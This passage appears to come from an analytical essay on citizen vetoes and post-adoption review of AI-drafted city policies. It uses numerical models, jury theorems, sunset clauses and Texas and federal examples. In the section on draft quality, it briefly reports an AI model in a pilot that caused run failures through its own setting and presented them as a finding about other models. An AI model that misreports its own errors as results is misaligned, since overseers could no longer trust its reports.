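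*p* = *bL* / (*bL* + *aG*)

Suppose *G* and *L* are both €1 million in the road-pricing city, and voters reject 30 percent of good proposals and 60 percent of bad ones. These rates are invented; real ones would depend on how far voters lean towards "No" and how long they have to study each draft. The veto then breaks even when about 67 percent of proposals are good. The table gives average results per proposal, in millions of euros.

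| Share of good proposals | Without a veto | With a veto | Outcome cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.689 | 0.291 |

The cost grows as proposals improve, but residents who keep the veto still benefit from the improvement. They get €689,000 per proposal when 99 percent are good, compared with €150,000 when half are. The cost grows because each extra percentage point of good proposals is worth €20,000 to a city without a veto and only €11,000 to a city with one.

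At the break-even point, the ratio of good proposals to bad ones equals (*b*/*a*) × (*L*/*G*). The fraction *b*/*a* measures how well voters can tell good proposals from bad ones. If they reject both kinds equally often, the veto helps only when the average proposal is harmful, and in that case the city should stop using the AI.

An AI system could also improve by making each good proposal more valuable. If *G* doubled and nothing else changed, the break-even share would fall from 67 to 50 percent, because each false veto would lose twice as much value.

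### When one bad proposal outweighs fifty good ones

Some mistakes do far more damage than a bad road charge. Suppose the AI drafts rules for the city's water supply, and the harm from a bad rule is 50 times the benefit of a good one. With the same rejection rates, the veto breaks even when 99 percent of proposals are good. At 99.9 percent, the veto costs €270,000 per proposal, nearly as much as if the AI never made a mistake.

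The city would struggle to tell when the AI had passed that point. Even if it adopted every draft and none turned out badly, it would need about 300 drafts to be 95 percent confident that more than 99 percent were good. At 20 proposals a year, that would take 15 years, and the city would have replaced the AI system many times by then. Where mistakes do about as much harm as successes do good, a few dozen proposals are enough to show whether the AI is well above the break-even share.

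Officials may also give a more capable AI more ambitious work. If the share of bad proposals falls from 10 percent to 1 percent but the average harm from each becomes ten times as large, vetoing all the bad ones prevents as much harm per proposal reviewed as before. A falling error rate is therefore a poor reason to drop the veto unless the stakes have stayed the same.

### When officials can ask again

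So far, a rejected proposal has disappeared for good. Now suppose officials resubmit every rejected draft until it passes, with a year between votes, and a benefit or harm that starts a year later counts for 95 percent as much. If each vote is a fresh draw with the same odds, a good proposal keeps

(1 − *a*) / (1 − 0.95*a*) = 0.7 / 0.715

of its value, or about 98 percent. A bad one keeps 0.4 / 0.43 of its harm, or about 93 percent. Everything passes eventually, so both kinds of veto turn into delay.

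A limit of one repeat vote gives very different results. The table shows the outcome cost per proposal in millions of euros, again with *G* and *L* set to 1.

| Share of good proposals | No repeat vote | One repeat vote | Unlimited repeat votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A single repeat vote reduces protection very little when half of the proposals are bad, and it removes about three-quarters of the cost when 90 percent are good. This is because voters are twice as likely to reject a bad proposal as a good one, so they are four times as likely to reject a bad one twice.

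Assuming that each vote is a fresh draw makes repeat votes look more useful than they are. If residents voted "No" because they would lose from the scheme, most of them will vote "No" again, and the second vote will add little except a year's wait. Repeat votes also take time that residents could have spent on other drafts. With unlimited resubmission, a good proposal needs 1.4 votes on average to pass, and a bad one needs 2.5.

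### How many checks does a proposal need?

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, model an organisation that receives good and bad projects and whose members sometimes misjudge them. With a single checker, their condition for accepting every project unchecked is the same as the break-even condition above.

Sah and Stiglitz compare three arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, a project must win approval at every level. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. In a *committee*, everyone judges the project at once, and it needs a set number of approvals. A council followed by a citizen veto is a hierarchy. Repeat votes work like a polyarchy, except that in Sah and Stiglitz's model the same unit never judges a project twice.

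Their main result for hierarchies is that the best number of levels falls as projects improve. The next table applies this to the city, assuming that each level makes mistakes independently, at the same rates as the voters, and that checking costs nothing.

| Share of good proposals | Best number of checks | Average result (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.26 |
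| 90% | 0 | 0.80 |

Whether a citizen veto is worth adding therefore depends on the checks a city already has. If a council has already screened the drafts this well, a veto is worth adding only when fewer than about 53 percent of the AI's original drafts are good, instead of 67 percent, because the council will have thrown out many of the bad ones before voters see them. But if voters and councillors rely on the same traffic forecast, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the veto will catch fewer bad drafts than this calculation implies.

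For polyarchies the opposite holds, because better projects justify more chances of approval. A city could start with no repeat votes and allow one once its AI had a good record. Sah and Stiglitz also find that a committee should require more approvals when projects are worse. For a panel of five residents with the same error rates as before, the best rule is to require four approvals when 20 percent of proposals are good, three when half are, and two when 90 percent are. A 60 percent supermajority threshold that suited a weak AI system would therefore need to fall as its drafts improved.

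Checking proposals also takes residents' time. If that time were worth €100,000 per vote, the break-even share in the first example would fall from 67 to 56 percent. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if checking had no cost, an organisation could eliminate mistakes by adding more people and choosing the right rule.

### Why a million voters can still be wrong

The idea that larger groups make fewer mistakes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Under his *jury theorem*, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of error falls toward zero as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 84 percent of the time, and among 1,001 people more than 99.9 percent of the time.

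With a million such voters, *a* would be almost 0 and *b* almost 1. The veto would stop hardly any good proposals and nearly every bad one, so it would be worth having however good the AI became.

Real voters read the same leaflet and follow the same parties, so their mistakes are not independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem with weaker premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose, for example, that 70 percent of good schemes are easy to understand, and 55 percent of residents support each one. The other 30 percent look worse than they are, and only 45 percent of residents support each one. A resident picked at random would reject 48 percent of all the good schemes. The whole electorate would reject only the 30 percent that look worse than they are, but adding another million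 voters would not lower that figure.

A large electorate can do worse than one random resident when many good schemes look bad. If 60 percent of good schemes look bad and get 45 percent support, while the rest get 80 percent, a random resident approves 59 percent of all good schemes on average, and a majority vote approves only 40 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's premises rule this out, so their reassuring conclusion holds only where misleading proposals are not too common.

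On this view, *a* and *b* depend mostly on how often the majority is misled, so the remedy is better information and discussion, not higher turnout. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann add that competence and independence are in tension. Residents who all study the same excellent briefing will know more, but they will also share its mistakes.

AI assistants could worsen this tension. Suppose residents ask the system that drafted a scheme to explain it, and as a result they reject only 10 percent of good proposals but also only 30 percent of bad ones, because the system misses the same flaws it missed when drafting. When 90 percent of proposals are good, the cost of the veto falls from €210,000 to €60,000 per proposal. When half are good, the benefit of the veto falls from €150,000 to €100,000. An assistant built by a different company would probably miss fewer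 of the same flaws, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

### Do people relax as advice improves?

The cost in the first table grows because voters keep rejecting 30 percent of good proposals no matter how good the AI's record is. If *a* instead falls in proportion to the share of bad proposals, from 30 percent when half are bad to 6 percent when a tenth are, the veto never worsens outcomes on average. With *b* still at 60 percent and *G* and *L* at 1, the outcome cost is −0.6(1 − *p*)², which is never positive. It is −€6,000 per proposal when 90 percent are good and almost nothing at 99 percent.

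Voters can't easily reject fewer good proposals without also letting more bad ones through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models reviewers who each get a noisy impression of a project and approve it if the impression is favourable enough. If they lower that bar, they reject fewer good projects and fewer bad ones. Voters should still lower it as the AI's record improves. If their impressions follow a bell curve, they separate good from bad as well as before, and 90 percent of proposals are good, then with the best bar they reject fewer than one in a thousand good proposals and about seven in a thousand bad ones. The veto then does almost nothing, which is right if mistakes do little harm. If a bad proposal does 50 times as much harm and 99 percent of proposals are good, voters should reject about 10 percent of good proposals and 31 percent of bad ones, and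 the veto leaves residents about €55,000 better off per proposal.

A veto is never worse than no veto if voters respond correctly to both the AI's record and the stakes. It can worsen outcomes when voters trust the AI too little and reject good rules. If they trust it too much, they lose some of the veto's protection against bad rules. In the water example, voters who relied on the AI's record and rejected only 1 percent of bad rules would lose nearly all of that protection.

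Older experiments suggest that people are slow to trust machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate than the person. The filter model shows the same pattern when 90 percent of proposals are good, with the city making the right decision 90 percent of the time without a veto and 69 percent with one.

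Both studies tested much weaker AI than today's, and neither followed the same people as their adviser improved, so they don't provide the data needed for the model. Examples from 2026 point in both directions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In terms of *a* and *b*, people are rejecting something good at a rate that its record does not justify. By contrast, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the research group Epoch AI dropped chart-making from its tests of AI because one model usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The group now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

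Epoch's staff saw many charts and could tell at a glance whether each one was good. A resident would vote on a road charge once and might wait years to learn whether it had worked. The chart example is therefore a better guide to how officials will treat AI drafts than to how voters will. Voters seem more likely to react to proposals that make the news, and a single scandal could raise *a* for years after the AI had improved.

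### How good are the drafts likely to be?

Policy drafting is open-ended work. The drafter has to decide which problem matters, find out how people will respond and weigh effects that have no common unit. AI systems do this kind of work less well than tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents produced when they attempted open-ended research.

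Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026, the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at those requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An AI that made this mistake with traffic data might interpret missing readings from broken sensors as a drop in driving.

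Newer models came out within weeks, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six tested in November met the employee standard either. Those six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

AI agents score lower on paid freelance work but are improving just as fast. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real projects in fields such as architecture and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The share of projects that the best agent completed at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance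 jobs* (July 2026).

None of these percentages can be used as *p*. A road charge that falls short of a professional's standard may still be much better than free entry, and city staff would revise the draft before anyone voted on it. A polished draft can also pursue a bad goal. For comparison, a country's score for business-friendly rules fell after 11 percent of the successful business reforms that Djankov and his co-authors collected. If the other 89 percent were good, the share of good reforms drafted by people was already above the 67 percent break-even point, at least among those that survived existing vetoes. At 89 percent, the veto in the example would improve outcomes on balance only if a bad reform did at least four times as much harm as a good one did good. But "business-friendly" is a narrow standard, and many residents would apply a different one.

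The veto's cost depends on the kind of mistakes in the drafts as well as their number. The business professor Ethan Mollick thinks the best models' remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors, and are harder to describe (Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Suppose 30 percent of the city's drafts are obviously bad and voters reject 80 percent of those, while 20 percent are subtly bad and voters reject only 30 percent of those. Overall, voters reject 60 percent of bad drafts, as in the original example. If a new system replaces the obviously bad drafts with good ones, 80 percent of drafts are good, but voters reject the remaining bad drafts no more often than good ones. The veto then costs €180,000 per proposal, compared with €120,000 if voters still rejected 60 percent of bad drafts.

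This is a reason to help voters find subtle mistakes, for instance by paying an independent team to look for flaws in each draft. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about new medicines. Clinical trials limit how quickly patients benefit from AI's discoveries, and they would next ask whether trials can become faster, because they see no use in complaining about the bottleneck or defending it.

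### Good by whose measure?

All of this assumes that a proposal is either good or bad and that voters are trying to tell which. Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same objectives and differs only in judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists.

Residents of a city have different interests, so some false vetoes involve no mistake. Suppose a road charge gives each of 40 bus passengers €500 and costs each of 60 drivers €100. The charge would leave the 100 residents €14,000 better off in total, but it fails by 60 votes to 40. If a better AI system raises the passengers' gain to €800 each, the vote stays the same, but the total benefit lost to the veto rises to €26,000. If the system instead used the extra €12,000 to give each driver €200, every resident would gain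 and vote for the charge.

Better information will not bring *a* down to zero if "good" means the largest total benefit, because drivers who understand the scheme perfectly will still oppose it. If "good" instead means whatever an informed majority would accept, the first scheme was bad and the veto was correct, although the bus passengers, who lost €20,000 between them, would have reason to disagree.

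The choice of measure can also hide a veto's value. Suppose officials score drafts by minutes of driving time saved, and 99 percent of the AI's drafts save time. By that measure the veto costs €291,000 per proposal and seems worth abolishing. But residents also care about noise and early-morning buses, and by their standards only 60 percent of the drafts are good, which makes the veto worth €60,000 per proposal to them. Officials who choose the measure can therefore make every veto look like a mistake, and the gap between the two estimates may widen as the AI gets better at saving driving time.

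The AI should not grade its own drafts either, because it could overlook the same flaws it missed when drafting. An independent body could score them instead, using a standard that residents approved before seeing any drafts. Even then, a single score would leave out anything residents had not thought to include, and a capable drafter would find those gaps before they did.

### Drafting with a veto in mind

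A veto gives officials a reason to check their drafts more carefully, because they might lose the vote. The model has so far left out this effect, which resembles bargaining models in which proposers invest in quality to win consent. At the original rates, a good proposal passes 70 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent, so replacing a bad draft with a good one raises the chance of passing by 30 percentage points. If passing a proposal is worth €100,000 to the officials, they should be willing to spend up to €30,000 on the improvement.

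How much better the drafts would have to be depends on how good they were without a veto.

| Share of good drafts without a veto | Share needed for the veto to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 85% | 100% |

When 70 percent of drafts are already good, the veto is justified if it makes drafting modestly more careful. Above 85 percent, no amount of extra care can justify it, because voters would reject 30 percent of the drafts even if all of them were good. These limits assume that a mistake does as much harm as a success does good. For the water rules, where mistakes do more harm, extra care could justify the veto until about 99.4 percent of drafts were good.

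The incentive also depends on voters' ability to tell good drafts from bad. If they reject 30 percent of both, careful drafting gains the officials nothing, and they would do better to spend the €30,000 on advertising. If voters trust the AI so much that they approve everything, the officials have no electoral reason to check its work. The veto then appears harmless because voters reject no good proposals, but officials may be taking less of the care it once encouraged. A city could test for this by having an independent team occasionally plant a known error in a practice draft and seeing whether the officials catch it.

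## Would review after adoption cost less than a veto before it?

With a citizen veto, voters judge a policy before anyone has seen it work. The road-pricing city could instead bring in the charge, watch the traffic for a few years and then decide whether to keep it. People could then judge results instead of forecasts, but if the charge was a mistake, they would have to live with it until the review.

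A city can review a law after adoption in several ways. A *sunset clause* makes the law expire on a set date unless the city renews it. Under a *scheduled review*, someone evaluates the law on a set date, but it stays in force unless the city repeals it. A *repeal vote*, like those in Italy, happens only if enough residents ask for one.

Experience of a policy can change how people vote on it. In the example based on Fernandez and Rodrik's work, drivers vote down a road charge because they don't know that they would gain from it. Once the charge was running, they would find out and could then vote to keep it. By then the charge would also be the status quo, so any bias towards existing policy would help it, even if it was a bad charge.

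### What five years of results are worth

Suppose a policy's benefit or harm arrives evenly over 20 years, and reviewers judge it after five. Having seen the results, they reject 10 percent of good policies and 90 percent of bad ones. In the filter model, voters judging drafts rejected 30 percent of good policies and 60 percent of bad ones. As before, a good policy is worth €1 million in total and a bad one costs €1 million.

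A quarter of a policy's gain or loss occurs before the review. On average, a good policy delivers €925,000 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9, in millions) and a bad one costs €325,000 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1). The table shows the average result per proposal in millions of euros.

| Share of good proposals | No check | Veto before adoption | Review at year 5 | Review at year 5, if all harm comes at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
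| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

When harm is gradual, later review does better than the prior veto in both rows. When 90 percent of proposals are good, though, it does no better than having no check, because the good policies it ends are worth as much as the harm it prevents. If all the harm comes on the first day, repeal prevents none of it, so review can only make outcomes worse. The prior veto then does better when half the proposals are good, but not when 90 percent are.

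The reviewers' lower error rates are assumptions. If reviewers made the same mistakes as voters and half the proposals were good, the review would be worth about €110,000 per proposal, less than the prior veto's €150,000. If 90 percent were good, the review would still be worth more, at about €640,000 compared with €590,000, because a late veto affects only three-quarters of the policy's life, which limits its harm as well as its benefit. When half the proposals are good, reviewers who are equally accurate on good and bad policies must be right more than 70 percent of the time for the review to be worth more than the prior veto.

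Waiting longer gives reviewers more data but leaves less harm they can still prevent. If they were wrong 20 percent of the time after two years, 10 percent after five and 5 percent after ten, the results in the first row would be 0.27, 0.30 and 0.23. These error rates are also invented, but the trade-off would exist with any realistic rates.

Some mistakes are not worth correcting once a city has paid for them. Suppose a tram line costs €50 million to build and brings €2 million a year in benefits, after running costs, for 20 years, so that building it loses €10 million. Five years later, the city has already spent the money and the line still has €30 million of benefits to come, so even perfect reviewers would keep it. Only a check before construction could have prevented the loss.

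### The case for laws that expire

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that lawmakers should use temporary laws far more often when they are uncertain. By the mid-1770s, most legislatures in the American colonies already had committees to report on renewing temporary laws, and the US Constitution limits military funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would force legislators to debate again whether to keep an army, and to vote on it in front of their constituents.

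Gersen mainly argues that lawmakers have more information when they decide a second time. The chance to correct the first decision is valuable if it was probably wrong, but if it was probably right, lawmakers repeat the work of passing the law, give its opponents an easy opportunity to end it, and learn little. This matches the table, where review at year 5 adds €300,000 per proposal when half of proposals are good and nothing when 90 percent are. An AI system that drafted better policies every year would weaken the case for making them temporary.

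He also thinks expiry dates suit new and frightening risks, to which the public often overreacts. Politicians can rarely resist the pressure to act, but an expiry date lets them avoid making the reaction permanent.

Review after adoption also gives lobbyists, who often know more than legislators about what a law will do, more reason to be honest at the start. Suppose a car-park owner falsely claims that the road charge will ruin him. If the charge comes up for renewal in five years, he will have to face the same officials, who will be able to see that his car park is still full.

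Kysar (2011) disputes much of this in *Lasting Legislation*. She argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that in practice they fail to restrain spending as their supporters promise. Gersen concedes that lawmakers may ignore the new information, or take less care over a law because it is temporary. People may also behave differently under a temporary law, which makes it a poor test of a permanent one. A driver who expects the charge to lapse next year won't sell her car, so the trial would understate how far a permanent charge reduces traffic.

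### When nobody acts

A sunset clause changes who gains from inaction. Elbridge Gerry made this point in the first US Congress, during a debate over whether an import tax should expire. Without an expiry date, he argued, the president or a single house could block repeal. In the terms of veto player theory, any one veto player can preserve a permanent law by blocking its repeal, or end a temporary one by refusing to renew it. With a sunset clause, the road charge would need the council's consent twice, and a council that had come to dislike it could let it expire without voting against it.

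The council may also fail to act by accident, because it runs out of time or gets stuck in another argument. Suppose this happens to one policy in five, whatever the reviewers recommend. Harm is gradual, and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Share of good proposals | Policy lapses if nobody acts | Policy continues if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.80 |

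Scheduled review and sunset clauses do equally well when half the proposals are good. When 90 percent are good, accidental expiry under a sunset clause costs €120,000 more per proposal than accidental survival under scheduled review. A city with a good AI system should therefore prefer scheduled review, unless it has reason to think officials would never repeal anything.

The people who benefit from a law can offset part of this disadvantage. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, note that supporters of renewal have to do the persuading, but people who have come to rely on a law are likely to join them. A bus company with a contract will probably campaign to keep the charge that pays for it, but drivers who save ten minutes a day because of the charge may not notice that it is about to expire.

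### Investors, lobbyists and habit

Expiry dates also weaken the commitment that a veto can provide. In the earlier example, a bus company spends €20 million on a depot and then earns €3 million a year after running costs. If its ten-year contract depends on a charge that expires after five years, it will have earned only €15 million by then. Ignoring interest, it needs at least a one-in-three chance of renewal to break even on average. The city could promise to honour the contract even if the charge lapsed, but it would then still bear the contract's costs after the charge ended.

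Renewals bring lobbyists back as well. Suppose an exemption is worth €1 million a year to the car-park owner, and he values each year's money at 95 percent of the previous year's. A permanent exemption is worth €20 million to him and a five-year one about €4.5 million. He will spend less on lobbying for the five-year exemption, but he will lobby again when it expires. Gersen points out that legislators might gain more from a series of short deals than from a single long one, which gives them a reason unrelated to learning to keep laws temporary.

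It is harder to say whether lawmakers renew out of habit. Gersen found only scattered cases, with mixed results. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. He concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm.

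Expiry dates can also disguise what a policy will cost. Underhill and Ayres describe how Congress gave many of its 2017 tax cuts an end date, which reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said lawmakers would probably renew the cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of the expiring income-tax cuts permanent. City officials could similarly understate the cost of a permanent subsidy by describing it as a five-year trial.

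Sunset clauses, which set a law to expire, did not raise overall support for proposed laws in a 2019 survey experiment by Underhill and Ayres. Each of the 1,639 American adults surveyed read a proposed law on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans. Some versions had no sunset clause, some had a fixed one, and in others expiry depended on an evaluation. The clauses made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. People facing a daily charge may have more reason to care about an exit than these participants, who had never lived under the laws they read about, and some voters do refuse a charge because they fear they will never get rid of it.

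### Half a century of reviews in Texas

American states have tested this idea on their own agencies through sunset laws. The first dates from 1976, and about half the states passed one within a few years. Many soon lost enthusiasm because the reviews took a lot of work. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

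Texas created its sunset process in 1977, partly because people saw government agencies as inefficient and outdated, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Each agency closes on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Before that date, professional staff evaluate the agency. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public then holds hearings and decides which changes to recommend.

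By 2025, Texas had completed 603 reviews, the commission reports in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The state had abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and merged 54 others or transferred their work, a total of about one for every six reviews. An abolished agency's work may still continue. In 2025, legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but moved the lottery to another department.

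Most reviews lead to repairs instead of closures. Reviewers of the state's alcohol regulator found laws that had hardly changed since 1935, and the resulting reform cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. In two recent sessions, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in low-risk fields, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 people and businesses held them, which suggests that Calabresi's verdict was too harsh for Texas, although his point about trivial rules may still apply to the rules for guard dog trainers.

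The commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985. That comes to about $27 million a year, roughly a dollar per Texan. The figure is the commission's own and depends partly on forecasts. The commission expects the 2025 changes to save $135 million over five years. It expects $147 million from a single item, a plan to place prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner, with costs elsewhere offsetting part of that. The savings will depend on whether the prison department carries out the plan. The total is also weak evidence of whether Texans are better off, since a state can save money by closing something useful.

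Legislators have adopted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. This figure measures how often legislators agreed with the reviewers, which doesn't show how often the reviewers were right. Reviewers who recommended only what legislators already wanted would score 100 percent. Estimating the reviewers' error rates would require following the policies they saved and finding comparable places that kept the policies they ended.

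The process has also changed who has power. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes review as a bargaining tool that helps legislatures limit the executive's influence over agencies. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that wants smaller government, complains that special interests use sunset bills to expand agencies. Legislators can hardly let an essential agency close, so its sunset bill has to pass, which makes it useful for attaching riders. Legislators can also postpone an agency's expiry date. One bill in the Texas Legislature proposed moving the date for the state's higher education board from 2025 to 2029.

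### Expiry dates for American energy rules

On 9 April 2025, President Trump ordered ten federal agencies and sub-agencies to issue sunset rules, which would put expiry dates on many of their energy and environmental regulations. The White House order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, set existing regulations to lapse one year after an agency's sunset rule took effect and new ones to lapse within five years. An agency could extend a regulation as often as it liked, for up to five years each time, if it found the extension warranted after inviting public comment. Weykamp and Weber (2025) reported that regulations would expire on 30 September 2026 unless agencies reviewed and extended them.

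The agencies did much less than that.

| Agency | Regulations covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | 53 | In effect from December 2025, except one provision; expiry due 5 December 2026 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Several | In effect from January 2026, partly withdrawn; expiry due 8 January 2027 |
| Department of Energy | 21 parts of the federal code | Withdrawn in July 2026; an identical proposal remained pending |

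FERC avoided the danger of accidental expiry by setting expiry dates for rules that hardly anyone would miss. FERC explains in *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) that it left out regulations it needs to keep energy supplies safe and reliable. The rules it chose include a transitional rule that mattered only between 2003 and 2005, several requirements for paper copies, and 17 rules for applying sections of a law that Congress had repealed. These look a lot like Calabresi's trivial regulations. FERC had, in effect, reviewed its rules before setting the expiry dates, and could have repealed these rules without using expiry dates.

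The Department of Energy's list was more contentious and included protections for contractors' employees and penalties for security violations involving classified information. The department expected little objection but received enough to withdraw the rule, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). One commenter argued that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. This is a risk whenever regulations expire by default, especially if the officials who must act to keep them would like them gone.

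Expiry might not free companies from much, either. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Pursues Deregulation in a Trio of Orders* (2025) notes that they would still have to obey the laws behind the regulations, but without detailed rules on how to comply. Private citizens could still sue them under some of those laws. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) adds that the order created no equivalent of the Texas commission. Each agency reviews its own rules, though it must coordinate with White House budget officials and the administration's efficiency team.

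### Which decisions can wait?

The timing example suggests a mixed rule. Voters would keep a veto before adoption over measures the city could not undo, such as selling a park or demolishing a neighbourhood. Other policies would start without a vote and be reviewed after a few years. These would include the road charge, because the city could take down the cameras.

Few measures are completely reversible or irreversible, so the city needs a threshold for choosing between a prior veto and later review. When half the proposals are good and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, the prior veto is better once about 44 percent of a bad measure's harm occurs at adoption. When 90 percent are good, later review is better even if all the harm is immediate, unless bad measures do at least 3.4 times as much harm as good ones do good. Above 4.5 times, the prior veto is also better than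 having no check.

In this model, if harm is gradual and half the proposals are good, putting every proposal through a veto and then a review yields €260,000 per proposal, less than the €300,000 from review alone. The review would already catch most bad policies, so the main effect of adding a veto would be to block good ones. The veto would be worth adding only if fewer than about 41 percent of proposals were good.

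Later review would not necessarily save residents time. If the city adopted 20 policies a year, each lasted 20 years, and voters had to renew every policy every five years, they would eventually face 60 renewal votes a year. The city could instead leave the detailed review to professional staff, as Texas does. Staff review alone would improve policy but give citizens no control over it, so the city could also let residents force a repeal vote when they disagreed with the staff's conclusions. That vote would have no turnout quorum, because a quorum would help officials ignore the result.

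The harder problem is who decides which policies count as reversible. Officials who want to avoid a vote will be tempted to call every policy a trial. The 2025 order has a similar weakness, because the White House budget director may exempt a new rule from expiry if he decides it reduces regulation overall. Rules the administration likes could therefore become permanent, while others have to be justified every five years.

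The city could give the job to an independent body, which would estimate how much of the harm from a bad policy the city could not prevent or repair by the review date. Residents could challenge the estimate with a petition. In doubtful cases, the choice should depend on the stakes. Suppose 90 percent of proposals are good, but a bad one does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. Sending an irreversible measure to later review then loses about €400,000 on average, while holding a prior vote on a reversible one loses €280,000. The body should therefore require a prior vote whenever the chance that a measure is irreversible exceeds about 41 percent.

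A measure can also become harder to undo while it is running. After four years of the road charge, the owner of the central car park may have sold it for housing, leaving residents who want to drive again with nowhere to park. The body should check for such changes every year and bring the review forward if waiting would leave the city unable to reverse the measure.
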